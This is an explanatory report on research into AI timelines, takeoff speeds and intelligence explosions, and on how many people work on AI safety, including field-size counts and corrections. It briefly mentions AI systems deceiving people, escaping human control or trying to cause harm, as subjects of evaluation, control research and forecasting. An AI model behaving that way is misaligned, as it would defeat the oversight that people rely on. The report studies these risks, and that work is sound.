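# How much research goes into AI timelines and discontinuous progress, compared with technical safety work

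## What counts as research on AI timelines and discontinuous progress?

Research on AI timelines and discontinuous progress covers when AI systems of a given ability will exist, and whether progress towards them and past them will be smooth, sudden or self-accelerating. It belongs to strategy research, the study of which AI safety problems to work on, in what order and on what assumptions. AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Strategy research is a smaller part of the field, and much of the rest is technical safety work, which is research on making AI systems behave as intended. Technical safety work covers interpretability (finding out what a neural network computes internally), alignment methods (training a system towards the aims its makers had in mind), robustness (keeping it reliable on unusual inputs) and safety evaluations (testing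 it for dangerous behaviour).

Authors define "a given ability" in several ways, and a date forecast for one definition doesn't apply to the others. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do roughly all the cognitive tasks people can. High-level machine intelligence, a term from surveys, means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Transformative AI means AI that can change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

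### Three questions about the pace of AI

AI timelines are estimates of when AI of a stated level of ability will exist, usually given as a probability for each date. Some come from surveys. Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the long-term effects of AI. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, a 2021 podcast interview with Filan, she described a survey that she and her co-authors sent to researchers who had presented at two large machine-learning conferences in 2015. About a fifth replied. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years of 2016. When the question was about automating all occupations, they gave a 50% chance within about 120 years, although the two questions seemed basically equivalent to Grace.

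**Discontinuous progress** is a jump in capability much larger than the earlier trend predicts. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by the years of past progress it equals. Suppose a technology had been gaining two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new device now reaches 800. At the old pace, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the device arrived 95 years early. By this measure, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a message across the ocean. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many people credit with starting the deep-learning boom, was a jump of less than ten years over the previous two years of competition results.

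Whether progress counts as discontinuous depends on the trend fitted to past data. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps between 1637 and 1876 that were each equal to ten or more years of progress on a linear or exponential trend, but none that large on a hyperbolic trend. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls the underlying property lumpiness, meaning the extent to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones.

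**Intelligence explosion.** Here the question is whether AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI, so that progress accelerates sharply. A small real instance of the loop is the use of AI to find more efficient ways of multiplying matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. Whether the loop runs away depends on returns. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from the standard equation, in which $A$ is the capability of AI and $k$ a constant:

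$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

If $r = 1$, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress, and growth is exponential. If $r$ is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. The claim is that this curve could fit a large part of the rise in capability before some limit slows it. Hardly anyone expects a real system to follow the curve to infinity.

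The time each round takes matters as well as the return. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each round of fission multiplied the number of neutrons by 1.0006, and the total doubled every two minutes because a small fraction came out late. If none had been late, the same factor would have doubled the total every tenth of a second. For AI, the length of a round is the time it takes to build and train a successor.

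Takeoff is the common word for the course and speed of AI progress from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The term has caused much confusion because people measure takeoff differently. AI Impacts compares two usages. For the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a fast one lasts minutes to days. For the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards. The main measure in a takeoff-speeds report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy starts even earlier, with AI that falls short of human level but already has a huge impact.

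Timelines and takeoff research is a convenient name for work on timelines, discontinuous progress and intelligence explosions taken together.

### How the answers combine

People often run the jump and the loop together, as *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* complains, and assume that anything very fast must be a jump. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the disagreements about AI risk, pulls them apart. It counts as a discontinuity only a jump that does not come from self-improvement, and then sorts some well-known positions:

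| Position | Intelligence explosion? | Jump around human level? | Economic growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Accelerates steeply, with no significant doublings on the way |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | No | Accelerates steeply, after complete doublings of about a year |
| Robin Hanson | No | No | Doubles every few weeks to months |
| Sceptic | No | No | Doubles over years or longer |

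Hanson's row is the useful one for a newcomer because it has no jump and no runaway loop, yet the economy still doubles several times a year. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), Gleave, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, leaned towards a slower path but thought a similar combination was possible. He considered a discontinuity extremely unlikely, but found it plausible that GDP would double in six months before it had ever doubled in twenty-four. The blog essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this sort of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. It discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years.

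Progress can also jump without an intelligence explosion. The telegraph was a jump of this kind, since it could not design better telegraphs. In AI, the jump might come from a hardware overhang, in which there is so much spare computing power that the first human-level system can immediately be copied many times or run much faster. It might also come from a final component that makes all the others work. For example, software that is 99% of the way to emulating a human brain would presumably have far less than 99% of the brain's abilities.

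Timelines are a separate matter from takeoff speed. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement of OpenAI's strategy, its chief executive Sam Altman drew a two-by-two grid of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, which assumes that all four combinations are possible. He wrote that many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination.

Evidence about one question can still bear on another, but the arguments connecting them conflict. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which reconstructs the case for Altman's square, argues that if AGI comes soon, spare computing power will have had less time to accumulate, so takeoff should be smoother. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* argues that short timelines suggest few breakthroughs remain, and that the fewer remain, the larger a step the last one is, which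 makes a jump more likely. Even a researcher who was certain that AGI was five years away would have to weigh these two arguments before drawing conclusions about takeoff.

### Where the work came from

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the field. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. A few computer scientists, including Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec, later wrote equations for the idea. In 1998 Hanson modelled an economy run by emulated human brains. Much of the other work was informal and appeared in essays and online arguments, many of them by Yudkowsky, and in reports from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation where he worked. As late as 2013, Yudkowsky presented the growth of a self-improving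 AI as an open problem with very little formal work behind it. He also listed the date of an intelligence explosion among the things people would like to know but probably cannot.

AI Impacts, which began in 2014, turned to collecting data. Several people worked on its study of past technological jumps, which ran from at least 2015 to 2019, and the survey of machine-learning researchers dates from the same years. Around 2020, Open Philanthropy's own staff began estimating when AGI might arrive, based on the amount of computation that brains and evolution used (the "biological anchors" approach). They then extended that framework to takeoff speeds.

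From 2022, the work moved into specialised organisations. Epoch AI gathers figures on the computing power, data and money that go into AI models. METR tests what AI models can do and is best known for the time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI Futures Project writes forecasts and detailed scenarios. Forethought studies intelligence explosions and how to prepare for them.

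### What the two groups do all year

Grace's account to Filan gives a fair picture of what forecasters do. AI Impacts kept a large spreadsheet of every project anyone had thought of. In its last serious round of choosing projects, the staff scored each one for usefulness and for how well equipped they were to do it, then argued about those whose scores diverged. They broke questions that were too hard to answer directly into smaller ones until they reached something they could look up. For example, the question of whether AI progress will jump led them to ask how often technologies jump, and eventually how good cotton gins were just before Eli Whitney's. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* records around ninety suggested cases of jumps, and the published study covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. Most of the work is finding old figures, deciding what the earlier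 trend was and judging whether the new point breaks it. AI Impacts publishes the result as a web page with the conclusion at the top.

Technical safety researchers work directly on AI systems. In 2019, Gleave gave AI Impacts a list of open problems: image classifiers that fail on slightly altered pictures, game-playing systems with surprising weaknesses, and the lack of a good way to give machines information about what humans want. A researcher working on the first problem builds attacks on a classifier, retrains it, measures whether it fails less often, and writes a paper that others can check by running the code. The researcher gets an experimental result in days or weeks. A forecaster can check a figure about the cotton gin just as quickly, but it may take decades to find out whether the forecast based on it was right.

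### Work that sits on the border

Plenty of people fit neither description, and any count has to put them somewhere.

Capability evaluations are the largest difficulty in deciding what counts. A team may measure how long a task an AI model can finish to learn whether the model is safe to release, which is technical safety work. But the same measurements, plotted over several years, are among the main inputs to timelines. Similarly, a company can treat measurements of how far AI already automates AI research as a warning sign, and a forecaster can use them as direct evidence about the feedback loop.

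The economics of growth raises another problem, since some of its central work was never about AI. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model in which the growth of ideas depends on the number of researchers, $L$, and the stock of existing ideas, $A$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\delta$ is productivity per researcher, $\lambda$ (at most 1) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and $\beta$ (above zero) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Recent authors reinterpret $A$ as the efficiency of AI software and replace the human researchers with AI ones, whose number is the available computing power times $A$. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows, the exponent on $A$ then becomes $1 + \lambda - \beta$, so growth is explosive whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. An economist who estimates $\beta$ is therefore supplying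 one of the two parameters that determine whether AI progress would be explosive, perhaps without knowing of that question.

Governance work often starts from a forecast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of progress into years or months, but it is mainly about the challenges that would follow, so it could be classed as either takeoff research or policy. The most workable test is whether the main product is an estimate or an argument about when, how fast or how suddenly AI will advance. If it is, the work belongs to timelines and takeoff research; if the forecast is only a starting point, the work belongs elsewhere. Evaluations still fit only partly under this test. The test also has to be applied person by person, because even AI Impacts has worked on whether advanced AI would be catastrophic as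 well as on when it will come.

Counts of researchers usually use full-time equivalents (FTE) to account for people who split their time between topics. One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-time workers whose hours add up to the same amount. An economist who spends one day a week studying explosive growth counts as 0.2 FTE.

Two further distinctions affect what we can conclude from a count. The first is between marginal value, which is the good done by the next person or dollar added, and the average value of those already there. Once somebody has compiled the history of technological jumps, everyone can use it, so that project may have been worth a great deal while a second one like it would add little. The second distinction is between a field's absolute size and one subject's share of it. If a field grows from 100 researchers, ten of them forecasters, to 300, fifteen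 of them forecasters, it has more forecasters than before, but their share has fallen from 10% to 5%. Someone can consistently hold that 300 people are far too few for the problem and that fifteen forecasters are too many.

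## How is the size of the AI safety field estimated?

Nobody keeps an official register of AI safety researchers, so the published figures come from a few people who listed the organisations they knew of and guessed how many staff at each one work on safety. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the fullest count. It estimates roughly 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical safety work and 500 in non-technical work (governance, policy, advocacy and strategy research). McAleese published the table behind each total, so readers can recalculate the totals and see which rows affect them most.

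### Earlier counts

The early figures were guesses made in passing. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) wrote that only about 100 people in the world were working fully on the problem of controlling intelligent machines, and that about a dozen of them had formal training in a relevant field. They compared the 100 with about 10,000 scientists trying to make machines more capable, which gives their figure of 1%.

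Later guesses varied widely. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, put technical safety work at about 30 researchers in 2017 and 100 in 2022, and a Vox article gave about 50 for 2020. Two forum posts from 2022 gave higher estimates, one of 100 to 200 and the other of about 150. These figures probably measure different things, since treating them as a single series would mean that the field lost 70% of its people between 2016 and 2017.

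Earlier figures were guesses, but McAleese based his first count, in 2022, on a list of organisations. He defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and left out subjects such as self-driving cars and biased algorithms. He gave each organisation a low, a middle and a high estimate. He then checked who had written on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, over about six months, and added about 80 people from outside the listed organisations. He arrived at a total of about 300 technical researchers and 100 non-technical ones.

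A few months later, Benjamin Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised 80,000 Hours' own estimate from 300 FTEs to 400. He left out people who were still training for the work, engineers whose systems might be useful for safety research but had another main purpose, and work on other AI harms that helps only indirectly. His notes, which also appeared as *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, show three methods with quite different results:

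| Method | Technical FTEs: mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs: mean (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff listed in AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Gavin Leech's estimate, which includes a share of academic computer science | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's 2022 list, slightly reclassified | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

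Hilton combined the three with a geometric mean, which gives a single high estimate less pull than an ordinary average would:

$$\sqrt[3]{196 \times 580 \times 267} \approx 312 \qquad \sqrt[3]{151 \times 100 \times 81} \approx 107$$

Together these come to about 420, in line with his published figure of around 400, which had a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. He also estimated about 800 people in complementary roles, from the ratio of researchers to other staff, but the interval for that figure is so wide (2 to 2,357) that the estimate is of little use.

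Hilton spent about two days on his estimate and doubted that more work would change anyone's decisions, since a field of 300 people and a field of 400 are both tiny. That seems right for his question, which was whether the world neglects AI safety, but less so for how the field divides its effort. Thirty people working on AI timelines would be 15% of the technical field by his lowest mean estimate and 5% by his highest.

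### How the 2025 count works

McAleese's second count follows the same basic method with a longer list. It has five steps:

1. He listed organisations, which he found with Google searches, an AI research tool (Gemini Deep Research) and data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.
2. He looked at each organisation's team page, its LinkedIn profile and its publications, and guessed its FTEs. For large AI companies he worked from the safety teams' research agendas and papers. For non-technical organisations with broad interests he guessed the fraction of staff who focus on AI safety.
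3. He gave each organisation a founding year, a closing year if it had one, and a single category such as interpretability or evaluations.
4. He added up the FTEs at the organisations that were active in each year from 2010 to 2025.
5. He fitted a curve to the yearly totals.

The first version listed 620 active technical FTEs at 68 organisations and 489 non-technical FTEs at 45. After readers pointed out errors, McAleese corrected the figures to 604 technical FTEs at 67 organisations and 500 non-technical FTEs at 49.

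| | 2022 count | 2025, first version | 2025, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 620 | 604 |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 489 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,109 | 1,104 |

McAleese calls the final figure for each organisation an intuitive guess. The table looks consistent with that, since a third of the technical rows are exactly 5 or 10. Six rows make up about 35% of the corrected technical total: the UK government's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) and Goodfire (29). An error of a third in one of these rows would change the total more than leaving out several of the small groups.

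The categories are rougher than the totals. Each organisation gets only one category, so all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, and the forecasters at the AI Futures Project count as advocates. "Non-technical" also covers a lot besides research. Of the 489 non-technical FTEs in the first version, only 181 are in rows labelled research or forecasting. Another 223 are in governance, including 50 at the European AI Office, a regulator, and most of the remaining FTEs are campaigners.

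### How fast has the field grown?

The two headline counts imply that technical safety work grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025:

$$\left(\frac{620}{300}\right)^{1/3} - 1 \approx 0.27$$

With the corrected figure of 604, the growth rate is 26%. McAleese reports lower rates of 21% a year for technical FTEs and 24% a year for the number of technical organisations. These are lower because they come from exponential curves fitted to all the years from 2010 to 2025, including the decade before 2020, when growth was slow.

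Another problem with the curve is that McAleese had no staff figures for past years, so he assumed that every organisation had its 2025 size from the year it began. The curve therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year DeepMind started, and ten each at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for a total of 50 people in the field that year. This inflates the early years and makes the curve too flat. A commenter who was around in 2015 recalled at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his model's figure of about 50 was too high. To reach 604 people in 2025, the field would have had to grow by 28% a year from 50 people in 2015, or by 35% a year from 30.

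The 27% is also uncertain, because the 2022 and 2025 counts used different lists. The corrected 2025 table has 386 technical FTEs at organisations that already existed in 2022, whereas McAleese's 2022 count for the whole technical field was 300. Growth from 386 to 604 would be only 16% a year, which is probably too low because it assumes those organisations already had their 2025 staff in 2022. The 27% is probably too high, since part of the rise comes from organisations that the first count missed. The true rate for the listed organisations is likely between the two, and the fitted 21% happens to fall in that range.

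A reader asked whether the field was starting to level off, as the last points on the chart suggested. McAleese answered that he had made the count in September, before it could include all of the year's new organisations. That explains 2025, but the slowdown in his table starts earlier. Technical organisations that began in 2023 account for 136 FTEs, and those that began in 2024 for 83. This is weak evidence that the field's growth slowed, because his method holds each organisation's size fixed after it is founded. If Anthropic had tripled its safety team since 2022, the chart would show no change in those years.

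#### The forecast for 2025

The 2022 count came with a model of its own, which predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. The first version of the new count found 620, so the forecast was 22% below the count (20% with the correction). At first sight the field beat the forecast by growing faster than expected. But most of the gap was already there in 2022. The old curve covered only researchers at listed organisations and stood at a little over 200 that year, while the headline figure was 300. It rose by about 28% a year. Had McAleese applied that rate to his headline figure, he would have predicted

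$$300 \times 1.28^3 \approx 629,$$

which is very close to what he later found. The fall in the fitted growth rate from 28% to 21% doesn't show that the field slowed down, either. In the old model each organisation grew steadily from nothing to its present size, which makes for a steeper curve than giving it full staff from the start.

#### Non-technical work

The rise from 100 to 489 FTEs in three years would be growth of about 70% a year. McAleese fitted a straight line to this part of the field and reports growth of about 30% a year, but a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

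Much of the jump seems to come from more generous counting. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 FTEs, about three times what McAleese found in the whole non-technical field that year. Some of them have certainly hired since, but the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre with broad interests in AI and society, is an example of the more generous counting. McAleese settled on 4 FTEs there in 2022 after a long exchange with a sceptical reader, then listed 25 in 2025. Google Scholar provides separate evidence of real growth, as he found 45 researchers with an "AI governance" tag in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. However, researchers choose their own tags, so some of the newcomers may have added the tag without changing their work.

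### Errors in the list

Readers of the 2025 count, including some from the organisations concerned, objected to several rows. The table shows how much each correction changes the first version.

| Correction | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Apart Research appears twice, at 10 and at 40; McAleese merged the rows into one of 30 | −20 | |
| Epoch AI appears on both lists, at 5 and at 20; remove it from the technical one | −5 | |
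| The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley has 18 technical FTEs, by one member's estimate, and not 10 | +8 | |
| Google DeepMind's safety team has at least 40 people, according to a commenter, and not 30 | +10 | |
| Perhaps a quarter of Leverhulme's 25 FTEs are relevant, according to a researcher there | | −19 |

The four technical corrections nearly cancel out, lowering the total by about 1%, from 624 to 617. The starting figure of 624 is the sum of the first version's rows for active organisations. It is four more than the printed total, which is why merging the Apart rows lowered the published figure by only 16.

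McAleese may have listed Epoch AI twice deliberately, to split its staff between the two kinds of work, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute also appear on both lists with different numbers. How to count Epoch AI would matter more in an estimate of the number of forecasters, where it could add 5, 20 or 25 people.

The Leverhulme correction lowers the non-technical total from 489 to 470 FTEs. The researcher who proposed it expected the same problem at other broad institutes, and named the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, which is listed with 15 FTEs. If only a quarter of those count too, the total falls to about 459. He also questioned how the list treats AI companies. It includes governance staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but has no rows for Anthropic or xAI.

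The objection with the largest effect on the total came from a commenter who noticed that McAleese's figures for earlier years had all been revised upward. The 2022 data showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 data showed more than 100 for the same year. This would happen if each new count found people who had been doing the work for years before anyone listed them. The latest count would then be missing such people too. From the size of past revisions, the commenter estimated that the true number was 50% to 100% higher, which would put the technical total at roughly 900 to 1,200.

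McAleese gave two reasons for the upward revisions. He had included more organisations, which supports the commenter's argument. He had also started assuming that organisations begin at full size, which raises the estimates for early years without identifying any more researchers. The 2016 comparison combines both effects, so the 50% to 100% figure is weakly supported.

The number of organisations is a cleaner test because it doesn't depend on how much each organisation grows. McAleese's 2022 technical list had 20 organisations, while the corrected 2025 list has 39 that existed by 2022, including a few one-person projects. Some staff of the missing organisations were probably among the 80 extra people he had found through the Alignment Forum, so the shortfall in people was smaller than the shortfall in organisations. Still, the 2022 list missed about half the organisations then active, so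 the 2025 list is probably incomplete too. The 2025 count also has no general row for independent researchers, though McAleese said he might add one.

### People at safety organisations and people doing safety work

The CHAI member who corrected his own centre's figure also argued that McAleese had counted people who work at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. That count wrongly includes staff at those organisations who do other things, and it misses the many researchers who work on safety elsewhere. He expected the second error to be larger, and could vouch for this in academic technical research, his own area.

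McAleese agreed, and gave the example of someone who calls herself a large-language-model researcher and divides her time between testing models on ordinary benchmarks and developing new alignment methods. She should count as half an FTE but counts as zero in his table. The CHAI member replied that he also meant people who work on safety more or less full time without using the label. Suppose that 1,000 academics of both kinds, none of them listed on a safety organisation's team page, spent an average of a fifth of their time on safety. They would add 200 FTEs, equal to a third of the technical total.

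Hilton's three methods give some evidence of this group's size. The method based on Leech's estimate tried to include academics by taking a share of all computer science research. Its mean was 580 technical FTEs, more than twice the 267 from McAleese's list, but the interval is very wide because the result depends on what share of computer science someone judges to be relevant. A critic of the 80,000 Hours estimate thought the whole distinction unhelpful, partly because it discounts researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from work that does count.

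McAleese had suspected something similar before his second count. In 2024 Vaipan, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether anyone had updated the old figure of 400 people, since many new organisations had appeared. McAleese replied by extending his model, in which 400 people growing at 28% a year become about 580 after eighteen months. He added that safety work in academia had probably grown faster than the new organisations, so the real number could be much higher.

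The CHAI member said many Chinese groups were also missing, including some that openly call themselves AI safety groups. The technical table has one clearly Chinese row, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 of the 604 FTEs. The member also mentioned "responsible AI" programmes at American universities, which might belong on the list if safety is defined broadly. McAleese's 2025 count has no explicit rule for such cases. Asked about the AI companies, McAleese said he included teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and could be missing many staff who work on safety only some of the time.

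### Figures from 2026

The AI companies are the only part of the field with a second detailed count. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column from March, Parmy Olson (2026) asked the companies how many people they had working on safety. They declined to answer, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3%.

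McAleese counts 85 technical FTEs at the first three companies and doesn't list xAI. At Anthropic alone, he counts 40 and Glass.ai counts 119. Six months of hiring could explain part of the difference, but the definitions probably matter more. Glass.ai included people who keep AI tools secure, people who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, fellows on temporary contracts, and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. Most of these wouldn't meet McAleese's requirement of full-time work on technical safety or interpretability.

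Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the figures were too low. Anthropic said that its 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, and that safety work was spread across its key teams. None of the three companies gave its own number. They have an obvious reason to want a high figure, but a search of public profiles will also miss people whose job titles don't show that they work on safety. Replacing the 85 in McAleese's table with all 373 would raise his technical total from 604 to 892. No other correction based on a published number is nearly as large.

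The newest figure for the field as a whole is much larger and much vaguer. Zershaaneh Qureshi's *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (80,000 Hours, 2026) estimates that "only a few thousand people" are focused on the most important challenges from AI. Three years earlier, the same charity's estimate was 400. The field has grown since then, but the definition has also become broader. Hilton's earlier estimate counted direct work on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe and tried to exclude indirect work. The newer one covers a set of challenges that includes AI systems escaping human control, small groups using AI to seize power, and people using it to design biological weapons.

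The wider definition may not explain all of the difference. Todd told a reader he was pretty confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, were working on misalignment, the risk of AI systems pursuing aims their makers didn't intend. Misalignment is only part of what McAleese's technical list covers, yet Todd's figure is at least three times McAleese's. Todd based his figure on knowing the organisations in the field, and gave no breakdown. He also said that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, but that they hadn't been published.

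McAleese's figure of about 600 is therefore best used as a count, probably a low one, of technical staff at organisations known for safety work. Todd's "thousands" may well be closer to the number of people doing the work anywhere, but it's too vague to divide by. Whichever total we use, we have to count the people working on any one subject by the same rule. Dividing the staff of a few forecasting organisations by "a few thousand" would make forecasting look rarer than it is, because the total would rest on a much broader definition than the staff count.

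## How many people work on timelines and takeoff?

Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who work on timelines and takeoff. Hilton's estimate of about 107 people outside technical work combines strategy researchers with everyone in governance. Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that people might be overrating timelines research, but wrote that he wasn't sure how much of it was going on. The figures below are therefore new calculations, based first on the rows of McAleese's 2025 tables and then on the organisations' own team pages from 2026. The specialised organisations appear to have about 4% of the staff in the tables. Including work done elsewhere, the total is probably between 20 and 80 FTEs.

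### Adding up the 2025 tables

Of McAleese's categories, only "forecasting" belongs wholly to timelines and takeoff. Epoch AI is the only organisation in it, with 5 FTEs in the technical table and 20 in the non-technical one. Anyone who wants a wider count has to add other organisations by hand:

| Count | Organisations added at this step | Total FTEs | Share of all 1,109 | Technical FTEs for each one |
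|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Epoch AI (5 + 20) | 25 | 2.3% | 25 |
| Middle | AI Futures Project (5), AI Impacts (3), Forethought (8), Transformative Futures Institute (4) | 45 | 4.1% | 14 |
| Wide | METR (31) | 76 | 6.9% | 8 |

McAleese's corrected total of 1,104 gives the same shares to one decimal place. The technical total in the last column excludes anyone already counted as a timelines and takeoff researcher.

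One advantage of the narrow count is that McAleese chose its category before anyone used his data to answer this question. But it wrongly assumes that everyone at Epoch AI works on timelines and takeoff and that nobody else does. It omits the AI Futures Project, which exists to forecast AI, only because McAleese put it under advocacy. The count also assumes that the two Epoch AI rows describe different people. If the 5 FTEs in one row are among the 20 in the other, the count drops to 20 FTEs, or 1.8%.

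For the middle count, we have to judge what four more organisations mainly do. McAleese classed three of them as "research", along with university centres on technology policy. This count probably gives the fairest share of the three, because it treats forecasters much as the tables treat everyone else. It counts Forethought's office manager as a takeoff researcher, but the tables probably count an office manager at an interpretability company as an interpretability researcher too, so some of the error cancels.

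The reason to add METR is that forecasters constantly use its time horizon measurements. But if measuring what AI can do is enough to count, two other organisations that McAleese put under evaluations also qualify: the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs, and Apollo Research, a London group that tests whether models deceive people, with 19. Adding all three to the middle count gives 145 FTEs, or 13% of the field. Few people would say that 13% of AI safety staff study timelines, so the wide count works only if METR's measurements differ in kind from the others. They do to some extent, because METR plots its results over several years and publishes the trend, but this is one of METR's projects and not all 31 people work on it.

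Open Philanthropy is also hard to classify. Its staff produced the biological anchors estimates and the takeoff-speeds report, and the tables list 15 research FTEs there. Including them would raise the middle count to 60, or 5.4%. But most of those 15 people presumably investigate grants, and the organisation may no longer employ forecasters.

Within technical safety work, McAleese's rows for active organisations add up to 122 FTEs in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, 11 in AI control (methods for using an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm) and 8 in agent foundations (mathematical theory about goal-directed systems). With 45 FTEs, timelines and takeoff would be much smaller than interpretability but several times larger than AI control. The single-category rule distorts this comparison, since none of Anthropic's safety staff count towards control. Even so, 4% of the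 field isn't an unusually small share for one subject, given how many there are.

Counting whole organisations is a crude measure because some of their staff don't do research and their researchers work on more than one subject. McAleese also seems to treat support staff inconsistently. His guess of 25 FTEs for Epoch AI is close to its whole payroll, including web developers. His guess of 3 for AI Impacts seems to leave support staff out, since an earlier version of its site listed three researchers and a support contractor.

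### Who works at these organisations in 2026

Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists 23 staff. Twelve hold research posts, counting the director, Jaime Sevilla, and two research engineers. The other eleven build software, design the site or run the organisation. One of the twelve, Jean-Stanislas Denain, is also listed among METR's technical staff, so it makes sense to count him there and leave Epoch AI with 22 staff, including 11 researchers.

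The list is incomplete. It omits Aiden Ament, a benchmarking researcher profiled in Epoch AI's *Aiden Ament*, and four of his five co-authors on a recent report, though some of those four may be outside collaborators. That report examines whether an AI model can turn published security fixes into working attacks before users receive the update. Another of Ament's reports covers how well AI reasons about assembling IKEA furniture. Both reports provide evidence of what AI can do now, which a forecaster might well use, but neither estimates when or how fast AI will advance.

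Epoch AI used to focus more on timelines and takeoff. When it announced itself in 2022, it had a founding team of seven and a mission to clarify when and how transformative AI would be developed, so all seven would have counted as researchers in this area. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* describes a much broader programme today. Its staff keep databases of AI chips, data centres and investment, and test new models on benchmarks, including their own set of research-level mathematics problems. They also poll people about how they use AI and take on commissioned research. Some of the programme is directly about the pace of progress, such as studies of whether AI companies can keep scaling up their models until 2030. If a third of the 11 researchers work on such questions, Epoch AI has about four people on timelines and takeoff, fewer than the seven it began with, even though its payroll has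 tripled.

One could reasonably count compiling the databases as indirect timelines research, since they exist so that people can make forecasts. That would put nearly all of Epoch AI's researchers back in the count. But the count for technical safety would then also have to include the people that work depends on, such as those who build software libraries and rent out computing power, and the tables leave most of them out.

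The AI Futures Project has grown from the 5 FTEs in the tables to seven people, five of them researchers. The team changes often enough that one 2026 version of its site lists Miles Kodama where another lists Brendan Halstead. Halstead and Eli Lifland are lead authors of the group's quantitative model of AI progress. Romeo Dean forecasts how many AI chips companies will make and how they will use them, but he also works on governing access to computing power. Thomas Larsen's main credit is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario written to illustrate a recommendation to American policymakers, so he counts under policy if we classify people by their main product. Daniel Kokotajlo directs all of the group's work. Counting Lifland and Halstead in full and half of Dean's and Kokotajlo's time gives three FTEs on timelines and takeoff, even though this is the group most people would name first if asked for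 an AI forecasting organisation.

Forethought's *About us* presents a similar problem on a larger scale. Forethought now has 13 staff, nine of them in research posts, compared with 8 FTEs in the tables. Its work starts from the expectation that takeoff will bring "a century’s worth of progress compressed into years" once AI can replace human researchers. But most of the questions on its list are about what follows, including how to control very capable AI, how to share the wealth it creates and what rights to give digital minds. Tom Davidson, whose forecast of takeoff speed appears above, is one of the nine researchers. It seems plausible that two to five FTEs work on takeoff itself and the others on what to do about it.

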